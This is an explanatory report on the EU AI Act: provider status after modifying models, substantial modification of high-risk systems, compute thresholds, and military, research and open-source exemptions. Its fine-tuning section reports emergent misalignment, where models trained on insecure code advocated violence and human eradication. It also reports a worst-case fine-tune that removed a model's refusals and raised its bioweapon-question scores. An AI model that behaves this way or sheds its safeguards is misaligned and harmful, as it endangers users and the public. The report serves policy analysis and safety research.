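Many companies customise a model without training it. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells a platform of chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The company writes instructions for each bot and connects it to the customer's documents, so that the model can look up passages before it answers. The company was unsure whether selling the bots under its own brand made it a model provider, but concluded that it did not, because the changes were too limited to alter the model's risk. It also concluded that it did not provide a high-risk system, because it excluded high-risk uses in its policy and by technical means. It still decided to keep technical documentation.

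The Swiss company Unique AI sells banks and insurers a platform for building AI agents. The platform uses other companies' models and adds document search and chains of prompts, without changing the models. On the basis of a legal opinion, Unique AI regards itself as a distributor rather than a provider when it hosts the software for a client. It is right that it has not modified a model, but its claim to be only a distributor is more doubtful, since a company that builds a system on somebody else's model and supplies it under its own name is ordinarily the system's provider. Unique AI excludes high-risk uses of the platform, and the label matters less as long as clients respect that exclusion.

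### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The test for high-risk systems is whether a change is a substantial modification, regardless of the compute used. Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system is supplied, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that was assessed.

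Under Article 25(1)(b), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who makes such a modification becomes the system's provider if the system remains high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Article 43(4), on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires a new conformity assessment whether the modifier sells the altered system or only continues to use it. The original provider also needs a new assessment if it substantially modifies its own system. By contrast, under the rule for models, a developer's further training never creates a new model.

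The concept comes from EU law on physical products. A factory that replaces a worn part of a press is maintaining it, but one that makes the press run far above its rated speed may have created a new product. Schnurr sets out the three criteria in the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 handbook on product rules: the product's original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard is different or the risk is greater; and somebody supplies the changed product or puts it into service. The new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects the change has not affected, and software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

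The AI Act does not make clear when a change "affects" compliance. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Read literally, this would include most updates, even one that made a system more accurate, because accuracy is a legal requirement. The Blue Guide's narrower test, which covers changes that create a new hazard or increase risk, is the better reading because the recital says it follows the established notion in product law. The literal reading would also give companies a reason to leave known faults in place.

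### One hiring tool, several changes

Schnurr tests the concept of substantial modification on a retailer that buys a high-risk tool for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the tool for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then starts using it to evaluate staff for promotion and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate it. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends who is suitable. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor did not anticipate them, which would make the retailer the provider of a high-risk system.

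The new data and the new purpose are separate grounds for this conclusion. Promotion is a distinct use on the Annex III list, so the change of purpose would probably be enough even if the retailer had added no data. New kinds of data could also be enough without a new purpose. If the retailer fed in attendance records from applicants' previous jobs, the tool might start to mark down people who had been ill or had cared for relatives, a risk the vendor would have had no reason to test for.

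In another version, the retailer adds no data or functions but uses the tool for all its vacancies, from warehouse staff to accountants. Schnurr finds this ambiguous, because the purpose expands within a single listed use. There is a good case for calling the change substantial, because the vendor assessed the tool only against a profile for entry-level shop work, and a ranking that is accurate for cashiers may be useless for accountants. The vendor could have avoided this by assessing a wider range of jobs at the start.

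Routine retraining is closer to maintenance. Suppose the HR department retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and its relative accuracy across demographic groups shifts slightly. If the vendor planned the retraining and set limits on how far accuracy may shift, retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. If the retraining was unplanned, even a small shift against one group raises the question of whether the tool still complies, because it may now treat some applicants worse than it did when the vendor assessed it.

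The HR department might instead use the vendor's settings to change how much weight the tool gives to each selection criterion and lower the score needed for the shortlist. This changes who gets an interview, but not the code or the model's parameters. The vendor must have expected customers to use the settings, so the retailer has a strong argument that the assessment covered them. The argument is weaker if the vendor tested only the default settings but let customers choose any others. A careful vendor would limit the settings to the range it has tested.

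Last, the vendor may replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the accuracy of the tool's predictions. Schnurr leaves open whether this is a substantial modification, but it is the strongest candidate among updates that keep the tool's purpose the same. The model performs most of the tool's functions, and replacing it resembles the change of software architecture in Recital 128. Since the vendor makes the change, it remains the provider and has to assess the system again, while the retailer remains a deployer.

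If the hiring tool uses the model through the developer's online service, an update by the developer can immediately change the tool's rankings, even if the vendor did not choose the new version. The updated version counts as the same model for the developer, however much further training it has had, but the vendor may now have a substantially modified hiring tool that needs a new conformity assessment. A vendor would be wise to insist on a fixed version of the model and notice before it changes.

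### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) has a special rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they are supplied. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes these systems as "automatically adapting" how they carry out their functions. A tool that adjusts itself to recruiters' feedback fits this description better than one that the HR department retrains once a year. But annual retraining can also avoid being a substantial modification, because the general definition in Article 3(23) already excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned.

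Planning for a new underlying model is harder because a vendor cannot assess a model that does not exist yet. A statement that the vendor will "upgrade the model from time to time" should not count as planning. The vendor could instead specify in advance the tests that any replacement must pass, including limits on differences in accuracy between groups of applicants. It is uncertain whether this would satisfy the Act, but it would give applicants much the same protection as a new assessment.

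The rule gives vendors a reason to define the first assessment broadly. As Schnurr observes, its scope affects who along the value chain bears the burden of later assessments. A vendor that assesses its hiring tool for every kind of job does more work at the start but frees its customers to use the tool widely. If the vendor saves money by assessing it only for cashiers, a customer that uses it for other jobs may become the provider. Until the high-risk duties begin to apply to hiring tools in December 2027, the Act does not require vendors to have made a first assessment, so there may be nothing to measure a change against.

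A planned change to one system can still cause problems in others. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses a chain of three high-risk systems from different vendors. The first predicts how risky an operation will be for a patient. The second uses this score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm after surgery. The first vendor updates its system under a plan it declared in advance, which makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the scores now mean something slightly different, and nobody has tested the other two systems with the new scores. The alarm system may perform worse even though its vendor has not changed it. The definition of a substantial modification does not clearly address this, because it covers one system at a time.

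A series of small updates poses a similar problem, since each may be too minor to count as a substantial modification while together they transform the product. Schnurr suggests that the authorities could require periodic checks of the updates' combined effect. These would take vendors some time, but without them a vendor could avoid a new assessment indefinitely by releasing its changes in small portions.

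### The missing guidelines

The Commission planned to develop guidelines on substantial modification during 2026, according to its list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Schnurr described them as forthcoming in June. The Commission does not appear to have published even a draft by early December.

Other EU product laws offer some help in the meantime. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of digital products, defines substantial modification in nearly the same way. The Commission's draft guidance on that law, as Schnurr describes it, distinguishes routine software updates from substantial ones by whether they introduce risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. It lists factors such as whether the update makes new kinds of attack possible, and gives examples of both kinds of update. For medical devices,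 an EU coordination group has published examples of significant and insignificant software changes, with a flowchart for telling them apart.

The method would suit hiring tools, but it would need different factors, because an update that makes a tool less fair to older applicants may create no security risk. Schnurr proposes criteria that include bias, robustness and interpretability, and wants the guidelines to cover changes to safeguards and human oversight as well as to the model. Under this approach, an employer that removed the recruiter's review of rejected candidates might have substantially modified the system even if the software stayed the same.

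## What experiments show about small amounts of fine-tuning

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that a small amount of further training can greatly change a model's behavior, but it adds new abilities less easily. The one-third threshold is therefore a poor guide to risk, though the alternatives also have problems.

### Measuring the change directly

A regulator could test a model before and after a modification and compare the results, instead of counting compute. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to measure the change. It is one of six studies of general-purpose models by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, published on 14 October 2025. It does not represent the Commission's position.

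One way is to compare capability profiles. Testers estimate the model's level in four broad cognitive domains from how difficult a question it can answer. They then add up the differences between the original levels (C) and the modified ones (C′):

d = |C₁ − C′₁| + |C₂ − C′₂| + |C₃ − C′₃| + |C₄ − C′₄|

Pacchiardi and colleagues measure the distance between a model and its modified version by adding up the sizes of the changes across domains. Raising one domain by two levels and lowering another by one gives a distance of 3. They prefer this sum to the largest single difference because it accumulates over successive modifications, as long as they do not reverse each other. It would therefore help when several firms in a chain each make a small change, a case the Commission's guidelines do not settle.

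The other way is to compare the two models' answers to individual questions and correct for the agreement expected by chance:

score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models agree on 90% of questions, and models with their accuracy would agree on 70% by chance, the score is 0.67. A score of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The score depends heavily on which questions the testers choose.

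Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because breadth defines a general-purpose model. Under their approach, a modification that improved a model at only a few tasks would not create a new model, even if one of those tasks were dangerous. They acknowledge that a model's propensities, and so its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave the details to future work.

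Direct testing takes effort, so the framework also considers proxies: the modification's cost and compute, the amount and variety of data, and the share of parameters changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to set a threshold for either approach. There is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a different one, so the choice is a matter of policy, and they lacked data on how many models would exceed each possible threshold.

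Another difficulty with proxies is that the same amount of compute can have very different effects depending on the training method. Removing skills or knowledge from a model is also much easier than adding them. Some modifications, such as storing the parameters at lower numerical precision, can change a model's behaviour without any training.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose an experiment in which researchers apply one common modification method to several models, vary the amount of modification and measure how much the models' profiles change. A regulator would adopt a proxy threshold only if the proxy predicted that change. The Commission had already chosen the one-third figure when the framework appeared.

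### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The resulting model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

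*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on only 6,000 examples of code gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

Domingues and colleagues tested how general the effect is by fine-tuning eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets that earlier work had linked to emergent misalignment, such as incorrect financial advice. Each dataset had at least 4,000 examples, and each model trained on it once. The team then tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They excluded items from the subject area of the training data, so that a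 model trained on bad financial advice did not count as misaligned merely for giving more of it.

The shift for each model is the change in how often it behaves badly after fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model behaved badly in 10% of answers before fine-tuning and 55% afterwards, the shift is 0.45 out of a possible 0.90, or 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with most models between about 0.2 and 0.3. It showed no clear relationship with model size.

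For twelve of the thirteen datasets, the team also fine-tuned each model on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones, using the same settings. The models trained on good answers barely changed. Both versions used roughly the same compute, so no compute threshold, however low, could have separated the harmful fine-tuning from the harmless.

The fine-tuning also used very little compute. At a generous 1,000 tokens per example, the formula from the previous section gives about 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP for one pass through 6,000 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model. The hypothetical hiring firm used 20,000 times as much.

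The experiment shows what can happen but not what is typical. The team chose the most overt version of each dataset, and few firms would knowingly train a product on wrong answers. They trained each combination only once and used other AI models to do the scoring. Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 percentage points on general ability tests, so part of its score may reflect reduced competence. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may be due to its unusual architecture, much of which the training method did not reach.

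The original developer may share responsibility for misalignment that appears after fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the misalignment to a pattern of internal activity that exists before any fine-tuning. Suppressing this pattern during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. A developer could look for the pattern before release, but a modifier with no reason to suspect the problem would not think to suppress it.

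### A worst-case test of an open-weight model

Someone modifying a model may also want to make it dangerous. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

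Further training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, despite training aimed at that skill. Its gains on professional-level cybersecurity challenges were within the margin of error.

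On average, the fine-tuned model still performed below OpenAI's o3, a closed model from the same year. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes.

These results fit the view that it is easier to remove something from a model than to add to it. Most of the gain in biology came from ending refusals and from web browsing, and the training did much less to teach the model new skills. A small modification can therefore make a capable model with good safeguards the most dangerous, because the model already has the abilities.

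Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They also compared their fine-tuned model with rival models that they had not fine-tuned. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model. The reassuring result applies to one model from August 2025, and the team warns that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

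### Specialist training and the one-third line

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and news information, used far more compute to train Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B for legal, tax and journalistic work. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company's researchers and their partners, puts the training compute at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, calculated by the Commission's method. The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole programme cost about $40 million, including staff and research that the company can reuse.

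The model's score on a test of long legal tasks rose from 70.6 to 85.7, close to that of the best closed model in the comparison. Its average over all the tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5, but its coding score, which the company did not target, fell from 43.9 to 39.9. So a modifier can add substantial specialist ability with less than a tenth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

Chen and colleagues compare their figure only with that 10^25 threshold and conclude that the systemic-risk duties do not apply. But the company could still be the modified model's provider in the EU. Its compute exceeds the one-third threshold if Alibaba used less than about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train the original model. If Alibaba's figure is unknown, the Commission's fixed thresholds apply.

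Before the legal training, the same team used a much smaller amount of training, 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP or about 210 hours on a single chip, to make a separate version of Qwen3.5-397B with different values. Its score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3, but its score on a safety test with adversarial prompts fell from 95.9 to 78.8, and its score on the long legal tasks fell from 70.6 to 56.3. The finished legal model recovered most of the lost safety score, reaching 93.4. These are the company's own tests of single training runs, but the changes are large.

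The table compares the three amounts of compute with the Commission's fixed thresholds:

| Further training | Compute (FLOP) | Ordinary original model (threshold 3.3 × 10^22) | Systemic-risk original model (threshold 3.3 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples, 70-billion-parameter model (estimate) | 2.5 × 10^18 | 13,000 times below | 1.3 million times below |
| Thomson Reuters' change of values | 5.1 × 10^20 | 65 times below | 6,500 times below |
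| Thomson Reuters' specialist training | 4.6 × 10^23 | 14 times above | 7 times below |

Developers' own practice also suggests that changing a model's behaviour takes far less than a third of the original training compute. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a smaller language model, gives about 235,000 chip-hours for the main training and about 4,000, less than 2% as much, for the later stages, including fine-tuning and alignment. If a developer can shape a model's behaviour with so little training, an outsider can probably reshape it with a similar amount.

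### Changes that use no training compute

Tools, instructions and agent software can change what a product does without any training. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count better prompts or access to tools as changes to the model, even though these may improve its performance. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute thresholds, including the one in the AI Act, and finds that none bases duties on inference compute, the compute a model uses when it runs. Yet using more inference compute is one of the known ways to reach advanced capabilities while staying below a training threshold.

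The gpt-oss experiments suggest that the benefit varies. Web browsing helped considerably in biology, but having many copies of the model vote on an answer did not improve its biology scores. In cybersecurity, generating extra attempts added no more than four percentage points.

Similar software can also pose very different risks depending on the information it uses. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, compare a model that searches an ordinary company archive with one that searches a nuclear regulator's files. Both products may use the same model, which neither firm has trained, but the second could reveal far more dangerous information. A firm could also instruct a model to produce hate speech through its system prompt, the standing instructions the firm gives the model. Hacker and Holweg would still leave most errors in document search to liability law and the rules on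 high-risk systems, because the fault lies in the system rather than the model.

### The case for a compute threshold

A firm can estimate its compute before training starts, but not how the model's behaviour will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can reliably predict behavioural changes from the amount of fine-tuning, and they doubt that one will appear soon. Hacker and Holweg consider compute insufficient on its own, but they call the compute threshold clear and predictable.

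The threshold also exempts small firms. Thomson Reuters got roughly 10^18 FLOP per dollar in its final training run, so fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples might cost a few dollars, or perhaps tens of dollars with less efficient training. Lowering the one-third figure would not solve the problem, because a threshold low enough to cover the harmful version would also cover almost every hobbyist and small business that fine-tunes a model, including those whose changes are harmless.

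The compute threshold may not be easy to enforce. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify the compute that companies report. This matters little for a small firm thousands of times below the threshold, because its budget makes its claim believable, but a company close to the threshold has a reason to report a low figure.

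Testing may also take less compute than defenders of the threshold assume. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) finds that a full audit of small fine-tuning methods takes minutes to hours of compute, and that access to the model is the greater obstacle. However, a test detects only the problems it is designed to measure. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the usual eight questions about misalignment but had become measurably more discriminatory.

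The best argument for the compute threshold is that crossing it would often do little to improve safety. Unless the original is a systemic-risk model, the required paperwork would not reveal that the modified model had become deceptive. The hypothetical hiring firm will have to test its tool anyway, because the tool is a high-risk system. A firm that fine-tunes an ordinary model for a general chatbot has no comparable duty under the AI Act, and lowering the threshold would not create one.

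## Military, research and open-source exemptions and how they are lost

The AI Act exempts some products from most or all of its duties, however risky they are. Most exemptions depend on who uses a product and why, so a product can lose its exemption without changing.

| Exemption | What turns it on | What turns it off | Who then has the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research, Article 2(6) | Developers make a system or model only for scientific research and use it for nothing else | Any other use, or a commercial release | Whoever supplies it or puts it to the new use |
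| Work before release, Article 2(8) | A developer studies, builds or tests a product before supplying it or putting it into service | Release, first real use, or a test in real-world conditions | The developer |
| Personal use, Article 2(10) | A private individual uses a system outside work | Professional use | The user, as deployer |
| Open-source systems, Article 2(12) | The provider releases a system under a free and open-source licence | The system is high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency rules | The provider, and any professional user |
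| Open-source models, Article 53(2) | The provider openly licenses a model and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information | The model poses systemic risk, or the licence or a charge makes it less than open | The model's provider |
| Military use, Article 2(3) | Somebody supplies or uses a system exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Any other purpose, even briefly | The body with the other purpose, or a provider that sells for both |

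Article 2(4) also exempts foreign authorities and international organisations that use AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation, provided they safeguard fundamental rights. For cars, aircraft and some other transport products, EU lawmakers apply the Act's requirements mainly through each sector's own rules.

### Research and work before release

The research exemption depends on why a product was developed as well as how it is used. If linguists train a model to study old dialects and use it for nothing else, Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts the model and its output. Under Recital 25 (reproduced in the AI Act Explorer), a commercial product remains subject to the Act even when a scientist uses it for research.

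The research institute in the invented case therefore gets no exemption for the hiring model, which the firm developed to rank job applicants. It may not need one, since studying the model's mistakes is not a high-risk use. If the institute used the model to choose its own staff, it would have the same duties as any other employer.

Article 2(8) is broader in one respect, because it also covers commercial development. The exemption ends when the developer supplies the product or puts it into service, meaning its first use for the intended purpose. The legal scholar Michèle Finck argues that this exemption may add little, because most of the Act's duties begin only when a product is supplied or put into service.

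The exemption also postpones some work rather than removing it. A provider that releases a high-risk system has to document how it trained the system and where the data came from, which will be hard if it kept no records during the exempt period.

Read literally, the exemption in Article 2(8) would mean that developers need not notify the European Commission of a systemic-risk model until its release, because training is development. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, developers are expected to give notice during training if they already know that the model will reach the systemic-risk threshold. The better view is that the exemption covers the development work itself but not the duty to notify, which concerns a model that the developer intends to supply.

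### Real-world tests, public trials and private previews

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes this as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, to gather data and check that a system meets the legal requirements. The hiring firm may test an unfinished tool on old, anonymised CVs without any duties under the Act. If an employer tries the tool on a live vacancy, the firm is running a real-world test.

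For systems on the Annex III list, Article 60 sets the conditions for such a test. The firm needs approval for a test plan and, generally, the applicants' informed consent. The test may last up to six months and be extended once for up to another six, and the employer must be able to reverse or disregard the tool's predictions. A test that meets these conditions does not count as supplying the system, but a firm that ignores them may have supplied a high-risk system without a conformity assessment.

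A general chat assistant is often not high-risk, and in that case Article 60 offers its developer no special procedure. The developer must then consider whether a public trial counts as release. The Act's definition covers any supply for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview". A similar launch in the EU today would almost certainly count as release, because anyone could use the product for real tasks and the company would benefit commercially. The research exemption would not apply, because research would not be the product's sole purpose.

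*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that a university's website demonstration can count as an AI system because of its user interface. The Act applies to the university only if it also supplies the system commercially or puts it into service. A demonstration for readers of a paper is probably outside the Act, but one that local employers use to screen CVs is not.

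Private previews have a better claim to exemption. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a manufacturer that hands over pre-production units for testing has not yet placed them on the market. A developer could rely on this if it let ten companies look for faults in an unfinished model and its contracts barred any other use. Once those companies use the model in their business, the exemption is hard to defend, even if the developer still calls it a preview in the contract.

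Developers sometimes test unreleased models on public websites where visitors compare anonymous answers. These visitors may bring real questions from work, though, and the Act does not make clear whether this counts as a release.

A company can also lose the exemption without any outside user. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, citing Article 2(8). The Act's wording supports this view, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. A developer that only experiments on an unreleased model would remain exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it used the model to rank its own staff.

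### Personal use and open-source releases

Article 2(10) exempts individuals from the duties of deployers when they use AI for purely personal purposes, but the provider's duties stay the same. A job seeker who asks a chat assistant to compare two offers has no deployer duties, but a recruiter who pastes applicants' CVs into a personal account at home is using the AI professionally. The exemption mostly restates the Act's definition of a deployer, which already excludes personal use.

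The exemption for open-source systems is also narrow. It does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited uses or systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Almost no duties apply to other systems, so the exemption removes little. If the hiring firm gave its tool away under an open-source licence, it would still be the provider of a high-risk system.

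The open-source exemption for general-purpose AI models removes the duties to write technical documentation and to appoint an EU representative, but providers must still meet their copyright duties and publish a summary of training content. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model does not qualify if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires large companies to seek separate permission. Charging for the model can also end the exemption.

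The developer in the invented case published its model's weights, but the exemption does not apply because the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. If the developer had trained the model with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the same release could have qualified. Developers therefore get the least relief for publishing the weights of models that could do the most harm. A separate rule exempts suppliers of some open-source components from having to help the makers of high-risk systems comply.

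### Selling the hiring tool to a defence ministry

Unlike the research exemption, the military exemption can cover a product that was not originally military. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) quotes Article 2(3), which exempts systems supplied or used, "with or without modification", exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when somebody uses it for defence.

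A defence ministry that buys the hiring tool and uses it to sift intelligence reports therefore has no duties as a deployer. The firm still has to carry out its conformity assessment because it also sells the tool to employers. Under Recital 24, a system stays within the Act if its provider supplies it for both military and civilian purposes.

A supplier serving both military and civilian markets can sell a system that complies with the Act to both, although Vogiatzoglou concludes that it will have to develop at least two types, one compliant and one not. A separate military version would make sense if the ministry wanted functions that the Act restricts, but Vogiatzoglou doubts that building one merely to avoid the Act would be worthwhile.

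The exemption is less certain to apply if the ministry uses the tool to rank recruits. Choosing soldiers for a combat unit looks like a defence purpose, but choosing payroll clerks may not be, even when the employer is a defence ministry. In *Kreil* (2000), the Court of Justice applied EU equal-treatment law to jobs in the German army. In a 2021 Slovenian case, it held that EU limits on working time apply to soldiers except in situations such as operations and certain training. Neither case concerned the AI Act, which has its own wording, but the Court is unlikely to accept that everything a defence ministry does is defence. A ministry using the tool to choose clerks would be wise to meet the duties of an ordinary employer.

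### When the police borrow a military system

Recital 24 brings a military system within the Act if somebody uses it for law enforcement or another civilian purpose, even temporarily. Whoever uses it that way must ensure that the system complies, unless it already does. If an army lends the police a system that identifies faces in drone footage, and the police use it at one demonstration, this duty falls on the police rather than on the army or its contractor.

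The police would first have to check whether the use is legal. Article 5 bans live facial recognition in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions, and has applied since February 2025. The heavier duties for other high-risk police uses begin in December 2027. The police would then need evidence about training data, accuracy and risk management that the army may have classified. The contractor built the system outside the Act's scope and has no obvious duty under it to provide that evidence. A police force that could not obtain the evidence would have to refuse the loan.

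A recital explains a law but is not binding by itself. The word "exclusively" in Article 2(3) is enough to bring the police use within the Act. The binding text gives less support to Recital 24's rule that the police must make the system compliant, although a police force that uses the system for a new high-risk purpose could become its provider under Article 25.

Critics argue that dual-use products, meaning those with both military and civilian uses, will escape regulation. In Besliu (2026), *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, the political scientist Justinas Lingevičius objects that the Act does not explicitly address them, but recital 24 does. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi objects more persuasively that a check at the moment of civilian use comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected data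 or what assumptions they built in. He adds that authorities have routinely used tools for detecting terrorists against street activists.

The European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, has put €18 million into FaRADAI, a project on AI for military settings with little data, and €13.5 million into a system for handling cyber incidents on military networks. Besliu reports that no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to such systems after the projects end. An EU regulator could therefore miss a transfer to civilian use, though this doesn't show that one has taken place. One company involved, HENSOLDT, told Besliu that nobody had used its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes.

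The main reply to critics of the military exemption is that defence belongs to the member states. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security is the sole responsibility of each state. According to recital 24 of the AI Act, public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify adds that armies already impose procurement, certification and operational standards, which are mandatory in practice.

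This is a good reason for the EU not to supervise armies. It is a weaker answer when police borrow military systems, because military standards need not cover bias against protesters or the other risks of civilian policing. Governments could solve much of this problem through their contracts. Where police use is foreseeable, a defence ministry could make its contractor keep the records that the AI Act would require and let the police see them.

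### What counts as national security

The Act covers the police, but an intelligence service can fall outside it, so whether the Act applies can depend on the boundary between public and national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the retention of telephone and internet data, the Court of Justice defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including by preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Public security concerns the general and permanent risk of disorder and serious crime, while a threat to national security is more serious and either present or foreseeable.

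Vogiatzoglou doubts that a supplier can apply this distinction before selling a system, since a threat may change category later. Intelligence services and the police also increasingly work together. If they share a system for tracking suspects, using it in an ordinary drugs investigation means it no longer has the exclusive purpose the exemption requires.

Whether the exemption can cover private companies is also disputed. The Court held in 2020 that the national security exception covers only the state's own activities, and that EU law still applies when a state imposes duties on private firms. Article 2(3), however, applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity. Vogiatzoglou argues that it may therefore conflict with case law that ranks above the Act.

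That argument has a gap, because the 2020 case concerned EU privacy law that already applied to telecoms companies and that governments wanted to override on national security grounds. It does not clearly require EU lawmakers to extend a new regulation to every private contractor working on national security. The Court may therefore accept the exemption but interpret it strictly, as it does other security exceptions. A government could then struggle to present routine border management as national security.

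Data protection law limits the practical effect of the exemption from the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou points out that data protection law still applies if, for example, an intelligence service analyses personal data that an internet provider first collected. The exemption removes the duty to assess the system, but not the rules on those data.

### Whether the exemption covers the underlying model

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems, whereas Articles 2(6) and 2(8) exempt both systems and models. The difference suggests that a model's provider keeps its duties when somebody builds a military product on the model. This makes sense for a model on general release. The developer in the invented case published its weights for everyone, so it should not be able to stop assessing systemic risk just because one of its customers supplies an army.

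A model made only for defence is a harder case. The US company Anthropic already supplies dedicated "Claude Gov" models to national security users, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If an EU contractor trained a general-purpose model for a single intelligence service, then under a literal reading of Article 2(3) the contractor would have to publish a summary of the training content, which could reveal the service's sources.

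Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security, and the EU treaties let a state withhold information when disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A court would probably rely on these provisions to exempt the contractor from at least the duty to publish. If the contractor later licensed the model to civilian companies, it would have the ordinary duties of a model provider.

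### Contract terms as the remaining limit

When no AI law applies to military use, the vendor's contract may contain the only rules written for the product. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how much protection such a contract gives. The dispute is separate from the June 2026 US export order against two Anthropic models.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate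 the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. The same day, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

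The Pentagon used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the procurement law. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage military purchasing during an active conflict.

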